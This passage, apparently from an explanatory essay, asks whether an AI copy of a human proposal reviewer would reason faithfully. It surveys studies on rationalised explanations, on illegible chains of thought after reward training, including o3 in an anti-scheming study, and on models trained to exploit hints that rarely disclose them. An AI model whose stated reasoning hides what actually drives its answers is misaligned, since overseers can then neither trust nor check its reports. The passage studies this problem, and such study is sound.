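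A developer can run the same test on a copied reviewer by giving it two versions of the proposal, one from a famous university and the other from an unknown one. Suppose the first gets a 7 and the second a 5, and both sets of notes discuss only the methods. The notes then leave out whatever caused the two-point difference, and reading more of them would not reveal it.

People's explanations have the same weakness. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. For example, if the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but many people answer that it gets warmer. People were right 71 per cent of the time. When people in a second group were shown the questions they had answered wrongly, they tended to repeat their errors and sometimes defended them. DeepSeek-R1 was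 right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, but a model that was right 61 per cent of the time gave answers more like people's.

When the copy gives a false justification in its notes, it may therefore be accurately imitating the reviewer, who would give the same one. Five more pages on the stated reason would then only develop an argument the reviewer doesn't rely on, as with the reviewer who blamed small samples but really disliked the method. Developers can detect this with the hint experiments, but only for influences they think to vary.

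### Reasoning that stops reading like a person's

Models that learn from rewards can drift away from ordinary language. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rewards without first showing it examples of reasoning, and reported in 2025 that the model mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that o3's private reasoning used words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "vantage" in strange ways.

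The odd text has at least two possible explanations. It might be a shorthand that helps the model but not other readers. Or it might be left over from training, because rewards reinforce everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing, and do nothing to remove those words.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote passages that were hard to follow before giving a readable answer. When he let a model keep only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped. But when he sampled many answers to the same question, the ones with less readable reasoning were no more accurate. The model may have come to depend on such passages even though they are no better than readable reasoning.

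Either explanation is a problem for an imitation of a reviewer, because the reviewer can't endorse reasoning they can't read. Rewarding readable text would solve only part of the problem, because a chain of reasoning in flawless English can still consist of steps the reviewer would never take.

### Which failures a pure imitation would share

The drift in language comes mainly from reward training. A pure imitation learns only to predict people's words, so it should keep to normal English on material like its training data. Reward training can also widen the gap between what determines an answer and what appears in the chain of thought. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them under 2 per cent of the time. The loss of human variety described earlier also comes largely from training after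 imitation.

An imitation would still learn to rationalise, because people's writing is full of reasons they came up with after deciding. It would probably also judge some things worse when it reasoned in words. Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested were ordinary chat models without reward-trained reasoning. On the hidden grammars, GPT-4o scored 94.0 per cent when it answered at once and 62.5 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. The reward-trained o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent, so most of the loss appeared without reward training. An imitation would also have problems with small errors building up and with notes too good for a human to have written.

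It is harder to tell where the harm from reasoning too long comes from, because the models that Gema and colleagues tested had all had further training. But the harm can occur without training on rewards. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes small networks trained to work out a numerical rule from examples, using a chain of intermediate steps. More steps reduced the error when the training data covered what the new task needed, and increased it when the data did not. A copy that had learned only from finished reviews would be like the networks whose training data did not cover the new task.

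A developer could test how much reward training contributes to the problem by giving the fruit questions to a base model and its reward-trained version, and having both reason at the same set lengths. If only the reward-trained model lost accuracy, a plain imitation would avoid the problem. If both did, the developer would need to limit the imitation's reasoning or find examples of people who thought for that long and ignored the freezers.
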